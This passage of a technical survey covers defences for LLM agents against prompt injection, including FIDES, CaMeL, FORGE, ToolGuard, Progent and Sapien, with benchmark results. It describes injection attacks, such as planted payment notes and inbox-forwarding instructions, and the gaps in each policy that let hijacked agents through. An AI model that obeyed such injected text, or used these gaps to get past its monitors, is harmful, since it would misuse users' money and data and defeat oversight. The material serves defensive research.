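Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, took a stricter approach. Their system, FIDES, labels every piece of data and enforces two main rules:

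- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and the arguments that matter come from trusted data.
- The agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. If *R* is the set of recipients and *S* the set of permitted readers, the rule requires *R* ⊆ *S*.

The first rule forbids any payment that the model proposes after untrusted text has entered its context. On its own, this rule would make an agent nearly useless once it had opened an email from a stranger. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted data out of the context where possible, by storing it in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents.

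In the refund example, suppose the bank vouches for each transaction's sender, amount and date, but a stranger can write the payment note. FIDES would show the model the first three fields and replace the note with a name such as `#note_1`, so the model wouldn't see the stranger's instruction to forward $2,000. The model could still identify Dana's $40 payment and propose the refund, and its context would remain trusted.

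Sometimes the main model needs information from the hidden text. It can have a quarantined model, which has no tools, read the variable and answer a question. The answer normally goes into another variable. If the quarantined model can answer only yes or no, a policy may allow the answer into the main model's context, since one bit cannot carry an injected instruction, though an attacker might still cause a wrong answer. As a last resort, the main model can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the first rule blocks later consequential actions.

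FIDES does not prevent every effect of untrusted data. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, text in one of them could cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The main model would still send that summary to the right person. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could not send summaries of untrusted emails.

Information can also leak through the agent's choices. Suppose an agent sends a get-well card only if a confidential file mentions an illness. Anyone who sees the card can guess what the file says, even though no text from the file left the system. FIDES tracks direct copying of data and does not prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues considered it impractical to block all such leaks, because the agent could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects after reading anything confidential.

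*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proposes a less demanding standard. An agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing beyond what a reference version of the agent would reveal by carrying out the intended task. A reply to a meeting request inevitably reveals something about the user's calendar, so the standard allows that disclosure.

### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrives

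CaMeL, another design from 2025, makes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern. In CaMeL, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program that calls tools. Ordinary software then runs the program. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model, as in FIDES.

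For the refund, the program might look like this:

```
payments = list_transactions()
refund = incoming_payment_from_last_week(payments)
send_money(refund.sender, refund.amount)
```

A payment note can't add a second transfer, because the program is already complete and the privileged model never sees the notes. But an attacker may still be able to change a value the program uses. If the second line called a quarantined model to find the right payment, a stranger's note could cause that model to return the stranger's account number, and the program would then send the planned payment to the stranger.

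CaMeL tags each value with its origin and the people who may receive it, as Girrens and Wang explain. Each tool has a policy that uses these tags. For example, the policy for `send_money` could require that the account number come from a trusted source. These policies can be more precise than a trusted or untrusted label, but the protection depends on someone writing a correct policy for every tool.

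The main differences between the two systems are:

| | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| When the model chooses the steps | during the run | before the run reads untrusted data |
| What the planning model can see | trusted results, and untrusted ones if it opens them | the user's request, but no tool results |
| What the system forbids | consequential actions chosen in an untrusted context, and messages to people who may not read the data | steps outside the program, and calls that break a tool's policy on its arguments |

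Both designs limit what an agent can do with a to-do list that arrives by email. Under CaMeL, the privileged model cannot plan the tasks because it doesn't know what they are. Under FIDES, the model can open the list but then cannot carry out any consequential task on it. These limits are intentional, because an attacker could have written the list.

### A test on AgentDojo

Researchers often compare such defences using *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated tasks in four environments: office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill from a file or booking a hotel. Each environment also has attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The original 629 test cases pair each ordinary task with every attacker goal in the same environment.

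In each case, the attacker's instruction appears in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A program checks the final state of the environment to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Using a language model as the judge would be risky because the injected text could manipulate it too.

Palumbo and colleagues used a later version of the benchmark, with 949 attacked runs and 97 ordinary ones, and ran the full set five times for each defence. The agent used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the attacker knew which tools the agent had. In the results below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that keeps the original task prominent in the context.

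| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with its own provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The tool filter is an allowlist that a model writes for each task from the user's request. The FIDES policy judges the whole context, while the provenance policy checks individual arguments. The main rules of the provenance policy are:

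- If untrusted data may have influenced a message or payment, its destination must come from the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source.
- The user must have asked for this kind of effect, such as a deletion or a booking.
- The target must come from the user or the operator's records, or it must match a selection the user described.

The last rule covers requests such as "delete the largest file". The user hasn't named a file, so the monitor finds the largest one in the tool's listing and compares it with the agent's choice. The same kind of check would work for the refund to "the person who sent me money last week".

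An attacker could try to exploit this rule. After the agent deletes the largest file, a new listing would show the next file as the largest, and the agent could delete that one too. The policy therefore blocks a deletion if any listing in the agent's context shows a different file as the largest.

The difference between 0.6% and 0.9% means little because AgentDojo counts one of the Slack attacks as successful when the agent attempts it, even if FORGE blocks every harmful call. After the researchers corrected for this, 12 of 4,745 attacks succeeded under the FIDES policy and 10 under the provenance policy. In all of these, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE does not check.

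The defenses differ much more in how many tasks they complete than in how many attacks they prevent. Compared with the repeated request alone, the provenance policy prevented about 13 more successful attacks per hundred attacked runs but completed about 21 fewer ordinary tasks per hundred. The FIDES policy prevented about as many attacks as the provenance policy but completed about 50 fewer tasks than the repeated request alone. The tool filter prevented 11 attacks and completed only about 10 fewer tasks.

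On these figures, the filter looks like the best trade-off for low-stakes work. But like other allowlists, it leaves the task's own tools open to misuse, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that those tools were enough to carry out the attack in 17% of their original cases. They also caution that testing against a fixed set of attacks gives little evidence of how a defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker could concentrate on the cases the filter cannot stop. FORGE uses the user's request to decide what kinds of effect the user asked for, and rewording the injected text would not change that request.

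The provenance policy also has gaps. In one travel task, the user wanted a highly rated hotel below a certain price, and the attacker wanted the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. The policy had no rule for price or rating, so it allowed the attacker's booking in a few runs without the repeated request.

The comparison also covers only part of the FIDES design. Palumbo and colleagues applied its policy to AgentDojo's standard agent and do not describe hiding untrusted data in variables. The 33.2% therefore reflects how the labels limit an agent that reads everything directly. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones, such as those Zhang and colleagues used to test ActGov, would leave fewer attacks for enforcement to prevent.

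### Why labels spread too far

The FIDES policy scores low because of how labels combine. A join can turn a trusted context into an untrusted one, but never the reverse. Suppose one in five tool results contains some untrusted text, independently of the others. After ten results, the chance that the context is still trusted is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. After the first untrusted result, the monitor blocks every consequential action for the rest of the run, including those the user explicitly requested.

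Confidentiality labels spread in the same way. Each file the agent reads can remove people from the list of permitted readers but never add anyone. After reading one file that only Ana may see, the agent cannot send anything to Ben, even a note unrelated to that file. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) calls this problem label creep.

Costa and colleagues measured the cost with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. They compared a basic agent, which reads all tool results directly, with FIDES, which hides untrusted ones:

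| Ordinary tasks completed | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Label checks reduced the basic agent's performance most in Slack and banking, where over 40% of tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do. They didn't reduce it in travel, because the policy allowed many travel tools even in an untrusted context. Hiding data recovered part of the loss in the other three environments but lowered performance in travel, because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

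Girrens and Wang found a similar tradeoff in SPA, a system that writes a complete plan before it uses any tool. Label checks reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero but also reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks need outside data to determine an important action.

Paying a bill is the clearest case where rules about origin can fail. When the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from that file. If an attacker changes the number there, the forged number has the same origin as the genuine one, so no rule about origin can distinguish them unless the company also keeps the supplier's account number in a trusted record.

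### Making labels more precise

An agent can complete more tasks without human help if it plans around the labels. Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES with an agent, Prudentia, that knows the policy and avoids opening untrusted data unless necessary. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which marks it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user could endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is risky because an instruction hidden in the email would become trusted too. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 35.5% for a basic agent with labels.

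Another way is to estimate which inputs influenced the output. Costa and colleagues describe a method that looks for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. If this worked for the healthcare agent, the agent could write the parking reminder without the chart in its context, and the chart's label would no longer apply to the reminder.

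*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which traces influence through an agent's context and memory. On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint detected these flows with an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real flows that the system found. But NeuroTaint analyses a run after it has ended, so it cannot block an action. In a monitor, a missed influence would also matter more than a false alarm, because the data would lose a label that the safety of the action depended on.

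Labels also have to stay with data that an agent stores for later. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker wrote the account number on the invoice, that number is still unsafe on Tuesday. SPA stores the original label with the data. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only a description of the saved invoice, and the system retrieves the account number and its label when the plan runs. This avoids the gap in AWS's session histories, where a new session has no record of what the agent read in earlier ones.

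Someone still has to assign the first labels. For their AgentDojo test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company that deploys an agent doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it has to decide whether to trust a colleague's email, a shared calendar or the name on a bank transfer.

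## Who writes the policy and how it is fitted to the task

Deciding which data to trust is part of writing a policy. A monitor cannot correct mistakes in the policy, because it enforces the rules as written.

Policies come from three main sources, which differ in how much the author knows about the task and in who can check the result:

| Author | When the author writes the policy | What the policy can reflect | Who can review it |
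|---|---|---|---|
| A person | before deployment | the organisation's rules | colleagues, with the help of analysis programs |
| A model that translates the organisation's documents | before deployment | the same rules | the people responsible for the documents |
| A model that reads the user's request | at the start of each task | what this user wants now | the user, but often nobody does |

### Rules that people write

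Hand-written rules can be precise, and they stay the same until someone edits them. But rules interact, and a person who maintains hundreds of them cannot work out every combination. AWS chose Cedar for its gateway partly because a program can analyze these combinations. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so the program can turn a policy into a mathematical formula and reason about every possible request, while ordinary testing covers only a sample.

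Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The analysis can determine whether this set is empty, or whether a new version of the policy allows a call that the old version denied. AWS gives these examples:

| What the author wrote | What the analysis finds |
|---|---|
| Permit a refund if the customer's tier is Gold and Platinum | No request qualifies, because a customer has only one tier. The author meant "or". |
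| Permit a bulk discount if the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100 | Every request qualifies. |
| Permit refunds below $100 for Gold customers, and forbid refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers | The prohibition cancels the permission completely. |
| Change "no bulk discount on limited editions" to "no bulk discount on limited editions in orders above 200 items" | The new rule allows more. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. |

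The last change narrows an exception, though it looks like a restriction because it adds a condition. AWS runs the analysis when an administrator attaches policies to a gateway. If the analysis finds such an error, the operation fails and the administrator gets a description of the problem.

A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong. If the author types 5,000 instead of 500 as the refund limit, the rule is still consistent and still allows only some requests, but the agent can pay refunds of up to ten times the intended limit. Datalog policies have the same limitation. Palumbo and colleagues note that a program can search them for contradictions and redundant rules before deployment, though it may miss some problems when the rules are recursive.

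*LEANGUARD* (2026) writes its policies in Lean and proves mathematically that the monitor's verdict always agrees with the policy's formal meaning. In tests with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, agents without the monitor made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With the monitor they made none, and the share of completed tasks did not change significantly when the agents received an explanation of each refusal. On another benchmark, DTap, the monitor reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. The remaining attacks presumably succeeded without breaking the policy, and no proof about the monitor could prevent such attacks.

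### Translating a company's documents

Many companies already have written rules for their human staff, and a language model can translate them into a form that a monitor can enforce. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, such a system from IBM Research. The paper's main example is an airline's cancellation policy. Customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, they need travel insurance to cancel an economy ticket. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation before it cancels anything.

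ToolGuard turns the document into code before the agent starts work:

1. A model lists the rules that apply to each tool and quotes the passages they come from. It splits compound rules into smaller ones and sets aside any rule that nobody could check with the information available before a call.
2. For each rule, the model writes examples of calls that comply and calls that don't. Cancelling an economy ticket 18 hours after booking complies. Cancelling an uninsured one after 36 hours does not.
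3. A model turns the examples into software tests and writes a guard function for each tool. It revises the code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

When the agent proposes a cancellation, the guard runs first. It can check the arguments, read the conversation and look up facts such as the time of booking. If the call breaks a rule, the guard blocks it and gives the agent an explanation.

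People can review both the list of rules and the finished code, but the list needs particular care because the model misses some rules. Zwerdling and colleagues compared the results with a list they had made by hand for the airline's 14 tools. Of the passages GPT-4o selected, 88% were correct, but it found only 77% of those it should have. Adding irrelevant policies to the document made the results worse. Missing entries take a reviewer longer to fix than wrong ones, because finding them means going back through the whole document, so the researchers built an interface that shows which parts no rule covers yet.

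The code contained errors too. The researchers wrote 61 tests of their own, and the best guards passed an average of 82% of them when generated from the hand-made list and 75% when generated from the model's list. ToolGuard's own tests cannot catch every mistake, because a model that misreads a rule may write tests with the same misreading.

Even so, the guards helped on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The researchers ran an agent ten times on each task. With the policy only in its prompt, the agent succeeded in 45.0% of runs and all ten times on 5 tasks. With the guards, it succeeded in 68.5% of runs and all ten times on 11 tasks. The experiment left out the benchmark's other 28 airline tasks, so it does not show how often faulty guards obstruct customers with acceptable requests. Langflow, a tool for building agent workflows, now includes ToolGuard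 as a beta feature, according to its *Policies (Beta)*.

Palumbo and colleagues also use a model to translate prose, in their case into Datalog rules for FORGE. Because the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct, they check it for coverage (whether any requirement in the document lacks a rule) and faithfulness (whether any rule lacks support in the document). If either check finds a problem, someone has to revise the policy before FORGE enforces it. Sometimes the problem comes from ambiguity in the document rather than an error in the translation.

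Neither check ensures that a rule recognises the right situations. One of FORGE's rules for an airline forbids the agent from booking baggage that the customer hasn't requested. The rule matches the document, but FORGE still has to determine whether the customer made a request. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), the published policy does this by searching the conversation for words on a list, which can fail when customers use other words. A customer who asks to bring two suitcases might not get them if the list contains only "bag" and "luggage".

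On τ²-bench, the policies raised average task success across three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, success on the airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

A language model can recognise paraphrases better than a word list can, so some systems use one while the agent works. *ShieldAgent* (2025) extracts rules from documents such as the EU AI Act and a platform's terms, links them to types of action and gives them weights learned from data. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules, checks which of their conditions are true and calculates a verdict from the weighted rules. *NOMOS* (2026) points out that this keeps a model in the enforcement loop, so a model error can change the verdict even if the extracted rules are correct. VeriGuard proves in advance that its policy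 code meets a specification but still relies on a model to supply the code's inputs during the run. NOMOS compiles documents into structured data. Before the policy goes into use, it checks this data against the tools' declared parameters and replays old transcripts, both without a model.

### What a translator cannot settle

AWS lets administrators write rules in plain English, which a model translates into Cedar. The gateway's software checks the result against the tools' declared parameters and runs Cedar's analysis, and the model uses any errors to correct its translation. A similar process turns rules about earlier actions into Dogwood policies. It first splits the document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood cannot express. AWS does this before translating because such rules might otherwise become policies that pass validation but enforce the wrong thing.

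AWS gives examples of rules that the system should set aside. "Act in the customer's best financial interest" contains no condition on any action. A rule to remove Social Security numbers from a note would require the engine to change a call, but the engine can only permit or deny calls. A ban on wire transfers at weekends is clear, but Dogwood cannot determine the day of the week.

Other rules are enforceable but too vague to have a single translation. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* and its advice on Dogwood include these cases:

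| Wording | What the author still has to decide |
|---|---|
| "when the amount is reasonable" | the limit, such as $10,000 |
| "after a transfer" | whether an attempt is enough or the transfer must succeed |
| "recently" | the length of the period |
| "no more than three transfers per hour" | whether the limit applies to each caller or each account |
| "when A or B and C" | which conditions belong together |

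A human employee would settle most of these ambiguities from experience or ask a supervisor, but a translator has to choose one reading. The resulting policy will look just as precise if that reading is wrong.

One of AWS's own translations shows how a rule that looks correct can depend on the rest of the policy. The sentence "Do not initiate a transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified" reads like a prohibition, but it becomes a rule that permits transfers after verification. The rule works on its own. But because one matching permit rule is enough to allow a transfer, any other rule that permits transfers would let the agent skip verification. A forbid rule with an exception for verified callers would prevent this. The compiler accepts both versions, so AWS returns each rule next to its original sentence for the document's owner to compare.

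### Writing a policy for each task

A company's handbook can limit refunds, but it doesn't show whether a user has asked the agent for a refund or an inbox summary. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes a framework called Conseca, in which a model writes a new policy for each task from the user's request. UMass Amherst reports that Google now uses the design in Gemini Enterprise, its platform for company agents.

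Conseca uses one language model to write the rules that restrain another. This makes sense because the two models read different things. The agent has to read emails and payment notes from strangers, but the policy model receives only trusted context, such as data the user provided, so a stranger's note can't cause it to add a $2,000 transfer to the rules. The policy model also has a more limited job, since it writes the rules once and doesn't have to work through a long series of steps in which it could lose track of the goal.

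Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a model with the full context could predict the necessary actions more accurately than the isolated policy model. For the refund, the policy model has to write its rules before anyone has looked up Dana's name.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deal with this by letting a model revise the policy as the agent learns more. Their example is a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy changes as follows:

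| Information so far | Proposed policy | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| the user's request | allow only a search for Alice's email | starting policy |
| the to-do list | also allow reading recent emails, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack | expansion |
| the name of the Slack account | allow Slack posts only to that account | narrowing |
| recent emails, one with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox | might also allow `send_email` if the injection deceives the model | expansion |

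The model reads tool results when it revises the rules, so an injection can reach it. Progent limits the damage with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The solver compares the current policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′. If *P*′ allows only actions that *P* already allows, written *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

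*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could cause Progent to relax its rules. With the solver, such a change becomes a request for approval, but this helps only if the person or program that handles the request turns it down. Shi and colleagues tested several settings with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark:

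| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Starting policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the starting policy and every expansion | 0% |

The headline result of 1.0% therefore comes from a setting without the guarantee. Most of the protection came from the starting policy, which the model wrote before it saw any untrusted data. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review.

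Narrowing a policy can also cause harm. If an attacker could falsify the result of the Slack lookup, the model might restrict posts to the attacker's account. The solver would accept this narrower policy because the earlier one allowed posts to anyone, and the user's summary would go to the attacker.

### How Sapien describes a task

In Sapien, the policy engine by Tiffany and colleagues, the policy model still reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, but it can write rules that refer to results the agent hasn't received yet. For the refund, it can require that the recipient appear in the transaction list without knowing that the name will be Dana. The tool result then becomes data for a fixed check, so a stranger who controls part of the result cannot change the check.

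The language builds on regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to describe patterns in text. In a Sapien policy, the pattern consists of tool calls:

- **Sequence.** `read_inbox . send_email` requires the agent to read the inbox before it sends an email.
- **Choice.** `read_inbox + read_calendar` allows one or the other.
- **Repetition.** `search_web*` allows any number of searches, including none. A plus sign in place of the asterisk requires at least one.
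- **Interleaving.** `(read_inbox . send_email) || (search_web . post_msg)` allows the agent to switch between two subtasks as long as it keeps the order within each. Without this operator, the policy would have to list every possible order.

A policy can also store a call's arguments and result in a variable. For example, a policy for paying an invoice from a company called Acme would require the agent to read the list of invoices first. The vendor in the payment would have to be Acme, and a short Python function would compare the amount with the stored list. The policy model also writes these functions. If a call may repeat, the variable collects all the results, so a rule can let the agent forward only an email it has read.

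Some requests leave the work itself unknown, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob". A policy written in advance would have to allow almost anything after the agent had fetched the page. Sapien instead lets the policy model leave a gap:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

At first the agent may only fetch this page. Sapien then gives the tasks on the page to the policy model, which writes a sub-policy to cover them. Suppose the page lists two tasks: forward Acme's invoice to the accounting department, and email Alice a summary of a file. The sub-policy would allow one forwarded email and one new email, each to a fixed recipient.

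Here the policy model does read outside data. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this still reflects the user's intent, because the user chose to let that page supply the instructions. Someone who can edit the list can add a harmful task without needing a hidden instruction.

Code also can't determine whether an email is a fair summary of a file. For such conditions, a policy can have a language model answer a yes-or-no question, giving it only the texts it needs to compare. Text in the file might cause this model to wrongly answer yes. The policy would still fix the recipient and the number of emails, because a yes satisfies only that one condition.

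### The refund, step by step

In Sapien's notation, a policy for "refund the person who sent me money last week" could look like this:

```
list_transactions@past . send_money(
    recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender),
    amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))
```

The variable `past` stores the transaction list. The function `is_sender` checks whether the proposed recipient sent the user money in the past week, and `is_amount` checks the proposed amount against the payments received that week.

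Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton much like the earlier one for refunds, with the states "start", "listed" and "paid", and tracks the stored variables along with the current state. Suppose a hijacked agent makes several attempts to pay:

| Proposed call | Verdict and reason | State afterwards | Stored in `past` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_money`, $40 to Dana | deny, because "start" allows only `list_transactions` | start | nothing |
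| `list_transactions` | allow | listed | $40 from Dana |
| `send_money`, $2,000 to a stranger | deny, because both functions return false | listed | $40 from Dana |
| `send_money`, $40 to Dana | allow | paid | $40 from Dana |
| `send_money`, $40 to Dana | deny, because "paid" allows no further calls | paid | $40 from Dana |

The first denial covers the case where the agent takes Dana's name from an old email. The last prevents a second refund in the same task.

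However, the policy has a gap because each function checks only one argument. If a stranger had sent the user one cent during the same week, the stranger would count as a sender and $40 would count as a valid amount, so the agent could send the stranger $40. A stricter `is_sender` could close the gap by rejecting every payment unless exactly one person had sent money that week, but anyone else could then block the refund by sending a cent.

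Longer tasks need more than one current state. Suppose a user wants the agent to forward Acme's invoice and answer a question from Bob, and both subtasks start with an inbox search. When the agent searches for "Bob", the automaton cannot yet determine which subtask the search belongs to, because the policy leaves the search words open. Sapien therefore keeps both possibilities:

1. After the search for "Bob", one possibility assigns the result to the invoice task and the other assigns it to Bob's question.
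2. After a search for "Acme", each possibility assigns the new result to its other subtask.
3. When the agent proposes to forward a message, Sapien checks whether it is an invoice from Acme among the results assigned to the invoice task. This is true in only one of the possibilities, so Sapien drops the other.
4. When the agent replies to Bob, Sapien checks the reply against the result of the first search.

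Sapien allows a call if at least one remaining possibility permits it, so the agent can work in any order without declaring which subtask each search is for.

### A test with a fully hijacked agent

Most prompt injection tests measure how often an agent carries out a planted instruction. A low rate may mean that the policy works or that the model ignores injections. To measure the policy alone, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker completely controls the agent and asked whether any sequence of calls the policy allows would achieve the attacker's goal.

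They also assumed that every yes-or-no question to a model gets the answer the attacker wants. They treated a deferred sub-policy as allowing everything if attacker-controlled data influences it. They trusted only the model that writes the initial policy and the one that fills gaps using data the attacker hasn't touched.

For each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, they went through these steps:

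1. If the policy completely forbids a tool that the attack needs, the attack fails.
2. If the policy allows the benchmark's own example of a successful attack, the attack succeeds. This step applied only to AgentDojo.
3. Otherwise, another model receives the policy and the goal and searches for a sequence of calls that works.
4. The researchers decided the remaining cases by hand.

Besides AgentDojo, they used Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks that often take dozens of steps. Agents work with 32 applications, including GitHub, Notion and Google Workspace. Toolathlon has no attacks, so the researchers devised 212, all targeting the tools and data that the task needs. In one, the user wants a walking route across a campus and the attacker wants it to pass through dangerous construction zones. In another, the attacker changes a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation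 to hire.

They compared Sapien with allowlists that a model wrote for each task. The same model acted as the agent and wrote the policy:

| Test | Attacks blocked by allowlist | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% |
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% |
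| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Allowlists do well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. On Toolathlon they lose this advantage, and restrictions on the arguments and order of tool calls matter more. The choice of model may matter too. On a smaller Toolathlon sample with 40 attacks, the share that Sapien blocked ranged from 62.5% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 85.0% with Claude Opus 5.

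These figures cannot be compared with Progent's 1.0%, which also depends on how often GPT-4o ignored the injections. Fewer attacks would succeed against Sapien in ordinary use than the table shows, because the agent would resist some of them.

Most of the attacks that got through, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of text. The agent was allowed to write a file or message, but what it wrote was harmful. For example, a policy can make the agent save a campus route in the right file, but a Python function cannot easily determine whether the route is safe. This group also includes tasks in which the user told the agent to follow instructions from a source the attacker controlled. One AgentDojo attack, which accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark, only makes the agent include a certain sentence in its final answer. Sapien could not have stopped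 this attack because it involves no tool call.

Another 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon, and 1.8% on AgentDojo, exploited policies that were looser than necessary. Often the policy named the right folder or GitHub repository but not the exact file, so the attacker could change other files there. In one AgentDojo case, the policy model got a parameter's name wrong and left the real parameter unrestricted. Checking the policy against the tools' declared parameters, as AWS does with its translations, would have caught this.

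The remaining 16.1% on AgentDojo came from unrestricted reading. Sapien's policies often let the agent open any web page so it can explore, and one attacker's goal was only to make the agent visit a certain address.

### The cost in failed tasks and waiting time

When not under attack, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a policy, depending on the model. On the full Toolathlon benchmark, Sapien's success rate was within 4% of the rate without a policy. The researchers also ran 20 Toolathlon tasks with each of the four models. Agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 without a policy.

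Many of the failures occurred because the policy model had to predict what the data would look like. In one task, the user mentioned the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so an exact comparison failed. In another, the user wanted to change a standing order for rent that the bank's system had stored as a single payment, and the model that answered the yes-or-no question rejected the change. Other policies left out a tool the agent needed for reading.

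On Toolathlon, the stricter language allowed more legitimate work than the allowlists did. Sapien's policy model can allow `send_email` for a single message to a single person, where an allowlist would withhold the tool entirely. The policy also seems to help the agent plan. On Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with Sapien and without a policy, it needed 19.9% fewer model calls on average with Sapien.

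The largest cost is time, mainly for writing the policy:

| Average time per task | No policy | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon, writing the policy | none | 28 s | 148 s |
| Toolathlon, whole task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |
| AgentDojo, writing the policy | none | 18–23 s | 43–100 s |
| AgentDojo, whole task | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |

The Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the AgentDojo ranges cover the four models. Sapien takes longer than an allowlist because its policies are more complex and because the model reviews its first draft for mistakes, such as missing tools. Filling a deferred gap takes another 74 to 196 seconds. Checking a call against the finished policy takes less than a millisecond unless the policy queries a model.

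Two and a half minutes of preparation may be acceptable for an eleven-minute task, but a user who wants to refund $40 would probably find even a minute's wait annoying. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policy templates for similar tasks, or letting the agent start as soon as the first part of the policy is ready.

### Vague requests and wrong policies

A policy based on the user's request can be only as specific as the request. If the user writes "handle my inbox", almost any action on an email could be legitimate, so Sapien's policy will be broad. If two people named Bob have written and the user wants to "reply to Bob", the policy allows a reply to either, even if one is an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues propose that a future version detect such requests and ask the user what they mean before it writes the policy. Sapien also doesn't check whether a clear instruction is mistaken,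 so if the user names the wrong file to delete, the policy allows the deletion.

A policy generated from a clear request can still be wrong. A monitor can enforce it perfectly, but there is no formal guarantee that it represents what the user wants. Palumbo and colleagues raise this objection to Conseca, and it applies equally to Sapien. They therefore require FORGE's policy to be fixed before the agent starts, and accept that it won't adapt automatically to new kinds of task. They describe verified policy generation for individual tasks as an open problem.

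Their own translations from prose have no such guarantee either. But a company can have an expert spend a day reviewing a policy that will govern thousands of runs. Nobody will spend that long on a policy for one refund, and Sapien is meant to work without people writing or auditing the policies at all. However, a mistake in a company-wide policy affects every run until someone corrects it, rather than just one refund.

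The objection matters most where a single wrong policy could do serious harm. There, a company can use fixed rules to limit what the policy generated for a task can allow. Progent supports this by checking the fixed rules first and consulting the task's policy only if no fixed rule allows or forbids the call. The task's policy therefore can't override any fixed rule, including a permission. If the fixed rules allow `send_money` outright, the agent can send any amount to anyone, even if the task's policy forbids it. The fixed rules should therefore be mainly prohibitions, leaving permission for risky tools to the task's policy.

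## Approval by a second model or by a person

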